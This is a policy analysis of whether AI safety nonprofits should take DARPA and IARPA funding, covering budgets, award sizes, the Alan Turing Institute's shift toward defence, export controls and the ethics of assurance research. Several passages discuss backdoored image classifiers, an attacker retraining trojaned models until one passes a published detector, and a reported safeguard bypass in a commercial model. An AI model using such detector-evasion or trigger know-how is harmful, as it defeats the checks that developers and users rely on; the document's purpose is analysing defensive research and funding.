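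By law, the public also can't use the Freedom of Information Act for five years to force the release of proposals for research agreements, or of business plans and technical information that bidders submitted in confidence. A nonprofit might welcome this protection for an unpublished idea. Protecting ideas is a good reason to keep proposals private, but a weak reason to hide who received an award and how much it was worth. Consortium managers already have that information because they make the payments, so reporting it would add little work for a small member.

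## How much money is there, and which nonprofits have received it?

DARPA's budget is about a hundred times larger than the biggest recent philanthropic call for technical AI safety proposals. But little of that budget goes to assurance research, and a nonprofit that joins someone else's project receives only a small part of the project's funding.

Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027, according to DARPA. That would be an increase of almost 17 percent. The Department of War puts its research, development, testing and evaluation budget for fiscal 2027 at $343.7 billion, of which DARPA would get about 1.5 percent.

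### How much of DARPA's budget goes to assurance?

The Pentagon divides DARPA's money into program elements, budget lines that each cover many research programs. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* describes the basic research line that included AI Forge. The same line paid for miniature atomic clocks, new materials, sensors that help wounds heal, and tools for fixing software flaws. It had $293.1 million in fiscal 2025 for all of these.

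For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested no money for that line, but this is mainly a change in bookkeeping. According to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a new line with a request of $360.5 million consolidates and expands work that DARPA used to fund under its earlier basic research lines. The new figure is 23 percent higher than the old one, but the two may not cover the same programs, so basic research may have grown by less.

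DARPA's old budget line for basic research grew from $293.3 million in 2014 to $449.3 million in 2021, then fell to $280.5 million in 2024, even though AI was attracting far more attention by then. A nonprofit therefore can't assume that this funding will rise with public concern about AI.

Other budget lines fund more applied work. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes one for which the Pentagon requested $345.6 million in fiscal 2026. It covers AI and machine learning together with electronics, quantum science, photonics, materials, communications and cyber technologies. The Pentagon requested about $1.7 billion for a larger line, for advanced technology development. According to HigherGov, this larger line includes classified programs that the public budget documents don't describe, so any public estimate of assurance spending could be too low.

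If DARPA has four assurance programs under way (AI Forge, AIQ, CLARA and SABER), each with ten teams that receive an average of $1.5 million a year, the total would be $60 million a year, or 1.4 percent of DARPA's 2026 budget. The number of teams is a guess, and the true total could easily be half or twice as much, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near $4 billion.

Nonprofits would get only part of the $60 million in assurance money. At the 4 percent share that the Congressional Research Service estimated for "other nonprofits" in fiscal 2020, they would get $2.4 million a year. That share may be too low, because nonprofits led two of the four teams in TrojAI. If nonprofits got half of the money, they would have $30 million a year. But contract research nonprofits or similar institutes led both of those TrojAI teams, and such organizations would probably get most of the $30 million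 too.

### IARPA's budget

How much IARPA could pay is harder to estimate because its parent office, ODNI, doesn't publish IARPA's budget separately. ODNI does publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the intelligence agencies' main activities. ExecutiveGov reports that Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the program in fiscal 2026, up from $73.3 billion the year before, and that the agencies have requested $82 billion for fiscal 2027.

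These totals are a poor guide to IARPA's budget. The program grew by 6.5 percent in fiscal 2026, just after ODNI announced plans to shrink by nearly half. IARPA's budget could shrink while total intelligence spending rises, or the reverse.

IARPA's awards can also be hard to find. The U.S. Army Research Office issued the call for proposals for IARPA's TrojAI program, so searching federal records for "IARPA" could miss payments made under the Army's name.

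### How philanthropy compares

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, requested proposals for technical AI safety research in February 2025. It planned to grant about $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good proposals. The topics included backdoors, interpretability and AI control, and DARPA or IARPA has also funded research on each of them.

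The Department of War has announced the same amount, $40 million, for AI Forge, but the two figures cover different spending. Open Philanthropy planned its $40 million for new grants under one call, and that figure excludes its other spending on AI safety. The AI Forge figure is for a whole initiative, including administration, and the department has not tied it to a single year.

The rules on who can apply matter more than the totals. An independent nonprofit could apply directly to Open Philanthropy, starting with a 300-word expression of interest, but it could take part in AI Forge only through a university's bid. Open Philanthropy's $40 million was therefore much easier for a typical safety group to access.

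Individual philanthropic grants are not always large. In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each. A nonprofit might receive close to that amount as a junior partner in AI Forge. Many of the Schmidt Sciences grants went to university researchers, so this money was not reserved for nonprofits either.

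Philanthropists can also fund things that DARPA normally won't. A donor who trusts a group can cover its general running costs and let the staff choose their next project, while DARPA pays for a defined piece of work. A safety group could use a DARPA award to expand its research on testing AI agents, for example, but it would need DARPA's agreement to move the money to a more urgent problem later.

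DARPA has some smaller or less formal ways to pay people. It runs contests with prizes of up to $10 million and funds "seedlings", early projects meant to take an idea from what DARPA calls "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A seedling could suit a group with an unusual idea and no record of federal work, if a program manager is interested.

### What one award is worth

Known awards and spending caps are a better guide to what a nonprofit could expect than DARPA's total. The table compares them with the budget of a hypothetical safety nonprofit that spends $3 million a year. It assumes that each award lasts as long as its program.

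| Award or cap | Total | Length | Average per year | Share of a $3 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of an AI Forge project at the cap | $300,000 | 1 year | $300,000 | 10% |
| A CLARA team at the cap | $2 million | 2 years | $1 million | 33% |
| Kitware's contract under AIQ | $3.7 million | 3 years | $1.2 million | 41% |
| BAE Systems' contract under SABER | $3.9 million | 2 years | $1.9 million | 65% |
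| Lockheed Martin's contract under SABER | $4.7 million | 2 years | $2.4 million | 78% |

The first row is the most realistic for a nonprofit with no federal experience. The $300,000 equals about five weeks of the nonprofit's spending, and it would have to go to the AI Forge project rather than to rent or other staff.

The $300,000 might not cover the full cost of the project. Federal grant rules let an organization that has not negotiated its own overhead rate charge up to 15 percent on top of most direct costs, such as researchers' salaries. At that rate, $300,000 pays for about $261,000 of direct costs and $39,000 of overhead. If the nonprofit's real overhead is 30 percent, it needs another $39,000, probably from its donors. They would then be subsidizing military research, which some of them might not like.

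A lead award would change the organization much more. At the Department of Defense's rough figure of $200,000 per employee, the yearly income from a contract like Kitware's would support six people. A nonprofit with 15 employees would have to hire most of those six for the project or take them off other work. It would probably also pass some of the money to partners, as SRI did in TrojAI, and so keep less than the full award.

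A small nonprofit that has never recorded its staff's hours by project would also have to build an adequate accounting system to qualify for a contract like the one BAE received under SABER. DARPA judged the research too uncertain to price in advance, so it agreed to reimburse BAE's costs, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Since 2020, a standing DARPA policy has allowed such contracts for all of its research and development, as long as the contractor has an adequate accounting system. BAE already had one that the Defense Contract Audit Agency had approved.

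A reimbursement contract protects the nonprofit if the research is harder than expected, since it doesn't have to deliver a finished result for a fixed price. But DARPA pays only for costs that the rules allow and the contract covers. A nonprofit that kept poor records could do the work and still be unable to claim all the money.

### Which nonprofits have taken defense money?

The clearest cases are nonprofits that already do a lot of research for others. SRI and ICSI took part in TrojAI, SRI also received $5.4 million under ANSR, and Riverside Research took part in AI Forge. These cases show that nonprofit status doesn't prevent an organization from winning a defense award, but they are weak evidence of whether a group with fifteen employees and no contracts office could win one.

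Humane Intelligence, a small nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI systems, ran a pilot project for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. The Department of Defense announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three large language models on two possible uses in military medicine, summarizing doctors' notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses or bias.

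That is about four findings per tester. The number doesn't show how dangerous the models were, because it depends on how many questions people asked and what they counted as a problem. The exercise could still give the Pentagon a useful set of test cases, especially since doctors can notice a bad medical answer that a software engineer would miss.

In the pilot, Humane Intelligence provided a service by running a test with many people for an office that was considering buying AI tools. This was quite unlike TrojAI, where teams had to invent detection methods and compete for several years. METR and other groups that evaluate models have similar skills to Humane Intelligence, so they might find it easier to work for a Pentagon office that needs an evaluation than to win a place in a DARPA research program. The pilot's military use was also relatively uncontroversial. A group that would help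 check a medical chatbot might refuse to test software for choosing targets.

The Topos Institute, a small mathematics nonprofit in Berkeley, has received defense money for more basic research. Its mathematicians have acknowledged support from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in papers on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how systems fit together. Some of them have also worked on a British government program to make AI safe through mathematical models and proofs. Because the Air Force was funding mathematics rather than a safety program, Topos is only a partial precedent for a group that studies deceptive AI.

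Other connections are too loose to count as funding. Researchers in IARPA's TrojAI program used models from a contest that people at the Center for AI Safety helped organize, but that doesn't mean IARPA paid the center.

It would prove very little if federal records showed no awards to groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the robustness of AI systems. They may never have applied, may have applied and lost, or may have received money indirectly. Federal rules generally require the holder of an award to report its subawards, but not the further awards that those recipients make. A nonprofit's share of an AI Forge project, which would come through Riverside and then a university, could easily be missing from the public database.

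Research papers may be a better place to look, because recipients of the department's research money have to disclose it there. Unsuccessful bids and offers that a nonprofit turned down wouldn't appear in papers, so a group that wants credit for refusing military money would have to announce it.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, shows how much power a government funder can have over a research charity that depends on it. The government set up the institute in 2015, and it worked mainly on the environment, health and national security. In 2024, the Conservative government gave it a £100 million grant.

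The institute was in trouble before anyone told it to concentrate on defense. Its managers were moving to cut dozens of jobs and drop research projects. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the leadership, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. In March 2025, the chief executive, Jean Innes, told the Financial Times that the institute needed to modernize and focus on AI projects.

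In July 2025, Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, telling the institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as quoted in Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). "Sovereign capabilities" means technology that Britain itself controls. Kyle also wanted new leadership, and said that the government might review the institute's long-term funding the following year. The BBC described this as a threat to withdraw the money.

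Employees responded in August with an anonymous complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leaders of misusing public funds, creating a "toxic internal culture" and failing to carry out the charity's mission. They also said that Kyle's letter had caused "a crisis in governance" and that the institute could collapse if it lost the £100 million. Several of these allegations were unrelated to defense. The commission later opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

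The institute quickly gave in, and its leaders told employees they had promised Kyle to do more defense work. They called this "our duty" at a time of national need, The Stack reported, and set up a working group with government officials to choose the first topics. They also said important work on health and the environment would continue. Innes announced her resignation in early September. Two professors who ran a program to help public bodies use AI had already left in July.

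Ministers continued to call the institute independent. But in a written answer to Parliament that September, the minister Lord Vallance said the government was working with the institute and its public funder to deliver the secretary of state's "vision" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He said the institute needed to move from a broad range of projects to a more focused model.

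According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, the institute's leaders first told employees after Innes resigned that health and environment work might continue with money from outside the government. They later said that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities, and allegedly added that ministers weren't interested in digital society and policy. If this account is right, finding another funder would not necessarily have been enough to save a project.

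Kyle left the job that autumn, but the government did not change course. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the institute, published a review in April 2026. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers found clear evidence of excellent science but were not yet satisfied with the institute's strategy or value for money. They recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". They also wanted the institute to restore outside scientific advice, which could help protect its researchers from purely political choices. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026.

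The institute has defined its new mission fairly broadly. Its programs are meant to make British society "more secure, healthy and resilient", according to Holyrood. Its new chief executive, George Williamson, makes national resilience the priority and says Britain shouldn't depend on foreign AI systems that others could switch off. But he also wants to work on weather forecasting and farming, and treats climate change as part of national security, according to *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, UA.News' summary of his October 2026 Guardian interview. *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a job advertisement the institute posted on October 23, offers a senior scientist a salary of £96,000 to £115,000.

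By late November, the institute's position seemed safer. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. Their findings don't settle whether the government was right to narrow the institute's work, because reviewers assessing value for money judge the institute partly by the mission the government chose for it.

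If a safety nonprofit had one DARPA award, DARPA could end the project, but the award wouldn't entitle it to replace the nonprofit's chief executive or rewrite its mission. The Turing Institute was in a very different position because the British government had set it up as a national body and was paying for much more than one project. Losing a $300,000 award would hurt a nonprofit that spends $3 million a year, but it probably wouldn't force the nonprofit to close.

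The risk grows with the share of income that comes from one funder. If the same nonprofit won several awards and relied on DARPA for $2 million of its $3 million income, DARPA could influence its research without threatening it, because the managers would know which research DARPA liked and would have ten employees to pay. A large private donor can have the same influence, so some DARPA money could make a nonprofit more independent if it now relies on a single foundation.

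The Turing Institute's experience also suggests that nonprofits may be pushed toward military priorities even if they avoid military funders. Kyle made the demand as head of the science and technology department, and the institute's money came through a civilian research funder. A nonprofit that takes only civilian government grants could face the same demand after a change of minister or policy, especially if those grants pay most of its salaries.

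## What do classification and export control prevent a nonprofit from doing?

A nonprofit that tests public AI models and publishes its results can take money from DARPA and work much as it did before. Restrictions begin when a sponsor wants control over publication, or when the researchers need a model that the military uses. The nonprofit may then have to take foreign staff off the project, withhold findings from other safety researchers, and move the work to separate computers.

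### Four kinds of work

People often call any restricted research "classified", but many of the restrictions on AI assurance work come from other rules.

| Kind of work | What triggers the rules | Who may see it | What the nonprofit may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work | An authorized official decides that disclosure would damage national security | People with a clearance and a need to know, almost always US citizens | Only what the government declassifies or clears for release |
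| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | A law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting information that the government holds or pays someone to produce | People with a lawful government purpose; some markings exclude foreigners | Only what the agency releases |
| Export-controlled technology | The technology is on a control list, or the government demands a license for it | US citizens, permanent residents, and foreigners who have a license or don't need one | Civilian technology, if the researchers are free to publish it; military technical data, generally only with government approval |
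| Fundamental research | Researchers ordinarily publish such results and have accepted no restrictions | Anyone | Everything |

A single file can fall under more than one of these rules. The design of a drone's image classifier, for example, could be both CUI and export-controlled. CUI is unclassified, so nobody needs a clearance to see it. Private data isn't always CUI. GovSignals tells applicants to AI Forge that a university privacy agreement limiting access to data about human subjects doesn't by itself make that data CUI.

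The rules on classified information and CUI mainly concern information that the government holds or pays for. Export control applies to the technology itself, so it can bind a nonprofit that has never taken government money. The United States has two sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, military equipment and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover civilian technology with possible military uses. Whether a nonprofit needs a license under the EAR depends on the technology, the country, the recipient and the use, and most ordinary software can go to most countries without one.

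### The fundamental-research rule

The rule that protects open research dates from the Cold War. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that a good deal of American technology had leaked to the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The Reagan administration then set its policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

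The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research, and it should consider whether classification is needed before making the award. It must also review its awards periodically, so research that starts out open may not stay open.

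The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", a phrase that *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, called a loophole. Export control rests on statutes, so officials can still use it to restrict unclassified research. The Defense Department has nonetheless reaffirmed the policy more than once. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a memo by Under Secretary Carter repeated, almost word for word, a 2008 department memo that called classification the only appropriate means of control.

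The policy still shapes DARPA's programs. DARPA copied the 1985 definition into its call for proposals for AIQ.

The two export codes apply the idea differently, which matters to an independent nonprofit. Under the EAR, fundamental research can take place anywhere, and the researchers don't have to work at a university. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts results in science, engineering and mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish.

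ITAR is narrower. It treats fundamental research as public information only if the research happens at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022). An independent safety group is not one. It can still make information public by other routes, such as libraries, open conferences in the United States, or release approved by the responsible agency. But unlike the university exemption, these routes don't clearly protect a draft or an unfinished experiment. If a nonprofit joins a university's project, the exemption may not cover the nonprofit's own staff.

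This gap rarely matters for research on public models, because a general method for finding trojans in them is not normally military technical data. It could matter a great deal once the nonprofit receives a model built for a weapon.

### How a publication clause can forfeit the exemption

Under the EAR, a sponsor may review a paper before publication without affecting the exemption, but only to check that the paper doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied or endanger a patent. The patent check may delay publication only temporarily. A program manager could presumably also read a draft and offer comments, as long as the researchers could ignore them and publish.

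The exemption no longer applies if the government can refuse permission to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers that right a specific national security control, as are limits on sharing drafts with foreigners or on their taking part in the research. A general reminder that export laws exist, or that the government may classify information, doesn't count. If the government later lifts its restrictions, the results become exempt again.

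That may be too late for the nonprofit. Suppose a sponsor with a right of approval clears a paper in month twelve, but a foreign researcher has been reading the source code since month three. If the researcher needed a license, the nonprofit broke the rules nine months before the paper became public. Losing the exemption doesn't mean that a license was necessary, but the nonprofit should have checked whether it was.

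A side agreement can remove the export-control exemption just as a clause in the contract can. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns researchers that the exemption doesn't apply if a principal investigator privately agrees with the sponsor to restrict the findings. A nonprofit's director should therefore know about any confidentiality agreement an employee signs to get test data.

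Safety groups can also lose the exemption by being cautious about what they publish. A group may decide not to release a method of attacking AI models because criminals could use it, or may keep its test questions private. Once researchers decide to hold back technology or software from their results, it generally becomes subject to the EAR. Often no license will be necessary, but the group has to check before sending the material to a colleague abroad.

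AIQ's open publication terms applied only to work that DARPA accepted as fundamental research. DARPA asked bidders whether they thought their work qualified but kept "sole discretion" over the decision. If DARPA chose a proposal that didn't qualify, the bidder had to change the work or accept restrictions. A nonprofit could still walk away at that point, but it would already have spent time on an abstract and a full proposal. Any bidder would be wise to get DARPA's decision in writing before signing, and a junior partner would be wise to get one for its own part of the work.

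### Showing technology to a foreign colleague

If someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it can happen through a conversation or a look at a screen.

The EAR assigns people to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). An Iranian who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Under ITAR, which is stricter, every citizenship a person has held is relevant. The deemed export rules do not apply to people who have become US citizens or permanent residents, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*.

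The EAR's deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign researcher could therefore run a compiled detector without seeing how it works, which is of little use if their job is to improve it.

Both codes also exclude general scientific principles commonly taught at universities, according to UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*. An American researcher can explain to anyone how a backdoor attack works, but may need a license to explain how one works on a particular military system.

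### Export rules for AI models

Since November 19, 2026, the Export Administration Regulations have had no special category for the weights of AI models. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 for closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The category exempted published weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that it did not yet cover any existing model, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reported that the Bureau has formally rescinded it, including the category for weights.

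The replacement rule mainly covers advanced chips and the foreign data centers that use them, so it has little effect on a nonprofit that rents computing power in the United States. Nonprofits can also still work easily with open-weight models, because the EAR does not cover published technology.

The government can still restrict an individual model by letter, and it did so in June 2026. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon had told officials about a way around the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Business Standard's *Howard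 Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter as explicitly including deemed exports.

Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with more safeguards, but in July Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions (Mondaq, *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*).

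The order's legality is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the Bureau may have lacked that power. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his order applied to foreigners from all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

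A safety nonprofit that tests closed models over the internet could lose access in the same way, even if it refuses defense funding and gets all its money from foundations. A long project is safer if its tests can also run on an open model.

### What a facility clearance requires

To do classified work, an organization normally needs a facility clearance and clearances for the people involved. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the organization for the facility clearance and show that a real contract requires access to classified information.

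The organization's senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must be US citizens with clearances of their own. In a group of six, one person might fill more than one of these roles. If the founder and director is British, the group may have to put a US citizen in charge before it can qualify.

The government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. A charity has no shareholders, but reviewers can ask about foreign board members, donors, debts and contracts. A group that gets a third of its money from a London foundation and has a Canadian on its board would have to explain both, and might have to agree to keep the Canadian out of decisions about classified work. These ties don't necessarily disqualify the group, but resolving concerns about them can take many months.

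A sponsor in a hurry will usually prefer an organization that already has a clearance, such as a large contract research nonprofit. A small group without a clearance therefore has trouble getting its first classified contract, which it needs in order to get a clearance. Many AI safety groups recruit and raise money internationally, which makes this a bigger obstacle for them than for most small contractors.

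A nonprofit can contribute in two simpler ways. A cleared organization can hire one of the nonprofit's American researchers as a consultant and sponsor that person's clearance, or the nonprofit can give its software to cleared staff to run. TrojAI worked much like the second arrangement, since NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams never saw. If the model is classified, however, the nonprofit might get back only a score, or nothing.

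### The cybersecurity certification

Unclassified work can also require expensive changes to a nonprofit's computers. On November 10, 2025, the Department of War began phasing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into its contracts. The certification is meant to confirm that contractors protect the government's unclassified information as promised.

Level 1 covers ordinary contract information that isn't public. It requires 15 basic precautions, such as limiting who can log in, and the organization assesses itself every year. Level 2 covers CUI and has 110 requirements. Some organizations can assess themselves, but others must hire an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive programs, and the government does the assessment. Under the department's original schedule, outside assessments were to become a regular condition of Level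 2 contracts in November 2026, and the full system was to be in place two years later.

Level 1 should be manageable for most nonprofits. AI Forge requires equivalent protection, but GovSignals says a university can apply before it finishes setting up its systems.

Level 2 is much harder for a group whose staff share cloud accounts, work on their own laptops and discuss experiments with outside collaborators in a chat channel. The cheapest solution is probably to keep CUI on a few separate machines, or do the work that involves it on the lead organization's systems. A nonprofit that works only on public models and receives no CUI shouldn't need Level 2.

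### One detector, two kinds of model

Suppose a nonprofit with six researchers wants to build software that detects trojans in image classifiers. Four of the researchers are US citizens, one is a Canadian with a green card, and one is a German on a work visa.

They begin with public models and TrojAI's published data, and their award has AIQ's open terms. DARPA agrees in writing that the work is fundamental research. All six can take part, post their code online and discuss failed experiments with a friend in Berlin. They can publish every result, including a list of the trojans their detector misses.

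A sponsor then offers more money for the same work, but wants to approve each paper. With that condition, the new results are no longer exempt from the EAR, even though the models are still public. The nonprofit must now work out how the export rules classify its unpublished code before the German can read it, though it may well find that no license is necessary. It must do a similar check before showing drafts to the friend in Berlin. Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, so the Canadian can carry on unless the contract itself limits the work to citizens.

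Next, the Army wants to know whether the detector works on the classifier in one of its unmanned vehicles. It supplies the model's weights and some of its training images, marked as CUI and controlled under ITAR. The German has to leave this part of the project unless the State Department authorizes access. The Canadian can stay if the markings allow permanent residents. The nonprofit needs a protected computer system, probably at Level 2, and has to keep the files out of its shared folders and general chat. It can still publish the original detector, but the Army must approve anything it publishes about the vehicle's model.

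If the researchers adjust the detector after studying the Army's model, the new settings could reveal something about that model. Publishing the public version first and keeping the military version in a separate repository would make it easier for the nonprofit to show which parts it is free to share.

Finally, the Army asks for tests on a classified model. The nonprofit needs a facility clearance, or must send its American researchers to work for an organization that has one. The Canadian and the German normally can't take part. The four Americans can't tell them the results, even if the tests show that the detector all six built doesn't work. The Americans can publish only what the government clears.

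### Is the secrecy worth it?

Secrecy does a lot of harm in this field because researchers learn so much from failure. If the four Americans discovered that their detector misses a kind of trojan that could also occur in commercial models, but had to keep this secret, AI companies and other safety groups might go on trusting the same method for years. Outsiders also couldn't check a claim that the detector had succeeded. TrojAI was useful to people outside the program largely because it published thousands of models and the detectors' scores.

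Open research can't show whether a particular military system is safe. TrojAI's detectors often did well on one set of models and badly on the next, even when the task was similar. So a good score on public models is weak evidence about a classifier in an Army vehicle, and somebody has to test that classifier directly. There are also good reasons to keep the details of those tests private. If the testers found that a yellow square made the vehicle ignore people, publishing this before the Army fixed it would let an enemy exploit the flaw.

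DARPA's AIQ program uses open models and open software, which is evidence that a lot of assurance research doesn't need secrecy. DARPA also allowed foreign organizations to take part, subject to export and security rules. A small nonprofit can do this kind of work without a clearance and can involve all its staff.

For a fielded system, the nonprofit could try to negotiate the right to publish its method, its test procedure and a general account of what went wrong, while the military keeps the model and the trigger. The government might still refuse, since an enemy can learn from even a low score that a system is vulnerable. A nonprofit whose main purpose is to inform other safety researchers should turn down such work or treat it as a separate service, because it can't count on being able to tell them anything.

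## Does assurance research reduce risk or help armies deploy AI?

Even research that a nonprofit can publish in full may have effects its staff don't want. A method for showing that an AI system is reliable can prevent accidents, but it can also remove the unreliability that has kept the system out of a weapon.

Opponents of taking defense money for this research could argue that reliable systems get used more widely, that knowledge of attacks helps attackers, or that a military funder draws researchers toward its own problems. The evidence and the replies differ considerably from one claim to the next.

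### Reliability and wider use

DARPA expects assurance to increase the use of AI, which is the hypothesis behind AI Forge. In its guide to the program's challenges, DARPA makes the connection most directly when discussing provenance, the record of where a system's parts came from and what has changed since the last version. It argues that this record lets the military deploy AI at scale "with both speed and confidence".

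Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But he said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A test that gave them this confidence would remove an obstacle to letting AI choose targets.

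Whether wider use causes more accidents depends on how much use grows and on what the AI replaces. Suppose the military uses a system on 1,000 missions a year, and it makes a serious mistake on 20 of them (2 percent). Assurance research cuts the rate to 0.5 percent, so commanders use the system on 10,000 missions, and it makes 50 mistakes. If the extra 9,000 missions would not otherwise have happened, the research has led to 30 more mistakes. But if people would have carried out those missions with an error rate of 1 percent, there would have been 110 mistakes without the research, 20 by the system and 90 by people, so the research has prevented 60.

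These figures don't count the harm that commanders intend. A perfectly reliable weapon kills the people its commander means to kill, and someone who objects to those killings has no reason to welcome the reliability. Assurance is therefore easier to defend for a medical chatbot, where the main danger is error, than for a weapon.

Defenders of the research reply that the military will deploy AI with or without it. They are clearly right about office software and chatbots. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators in May 2026 that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). He said the department had also signed agreements to put models from nearly all the leading AI companies on its classified networks. All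 this happened before DARPA's AIQ program had found the mathematical guarantees it is looking for.

The Defense Department doesn't seem to hold weapons projects back until their assurance is complete, either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools, out of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

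If deployment doesn't depend on assurance, a nonprofit can improve assurance and help prevent accidents without causing much extra deployment. Bradley's comment suggests that this reply is weaker for weapons that choose their own targets, because a lack of confidence may be holding commanders back from using them.

The military can use a published method even if it didn't fund the research. If a foundation pays for an interpretability tool and the nonprofit posts it online, the Army can download it the same day. A nonprofit that refuses military money withholds only its researchers' time, which they might have spent adapting the tool to military systems or testing it on military problems.

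### Knowledge of attacks

Researchers who build defenses need attacks to test them on, and an attacker can learn from both. Suppose a published detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models. An attacker could download it, train trojaned models, and scan each one until one passes. If each model has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, this would take ten models on average, so the detector would give a buyer little protection. The buyer could respond by training a private version of the detector or using several detectors at once.

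A foreign government might have a strong motive to do this. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons into harming friendly troops or local civilians. A host country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. The United States therefore also has a reason to look for such weaknesses before an enemy does.

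The argument that published research helps attackers rests mainly on reasoning of this kind, since TrojAI's scans of public models found no coordinated attacks. A capable government could also discover most attacks on open models by itself, while a small developer might never hear of them unless someone published them. So publishing a general weakness in open models is usually easier to justify than publishing the exact pattern that blinds a particular Army vehicle. A nonprofit should also warn affected developers before it publishes.

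The US military can also be the attacker, because a method for fooling a vehicle's camera works on enemy vehicles too. A nonprofit that publishes the method to help defenders can't prevent that use. The department's policy on autonomous weapons wouldn't necessarily restrict it either, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. For example, software that automatically broke into an enemy's AI systems would not need the senior approval that an autonomous gun does.

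### The funder's questions

The critics' best-documented concern is the effect on the research agenda, because DARPA describes it openly. The agency wrote in the AI Forge guide that the program's focus would help steer the wider AI community toward capabilities vital for national security.

The technical challenges reflect military needs. One is to build a secure sandbox, which limits what an AI agent can do, "without degrading mission effectiveness". Another is to find ways to correct a running agent without disrupting fast-paced operations. A safety researcher might want to study when people should stop an agent even if that means the mission fails, but such a proposal would fit the challenges poorly.

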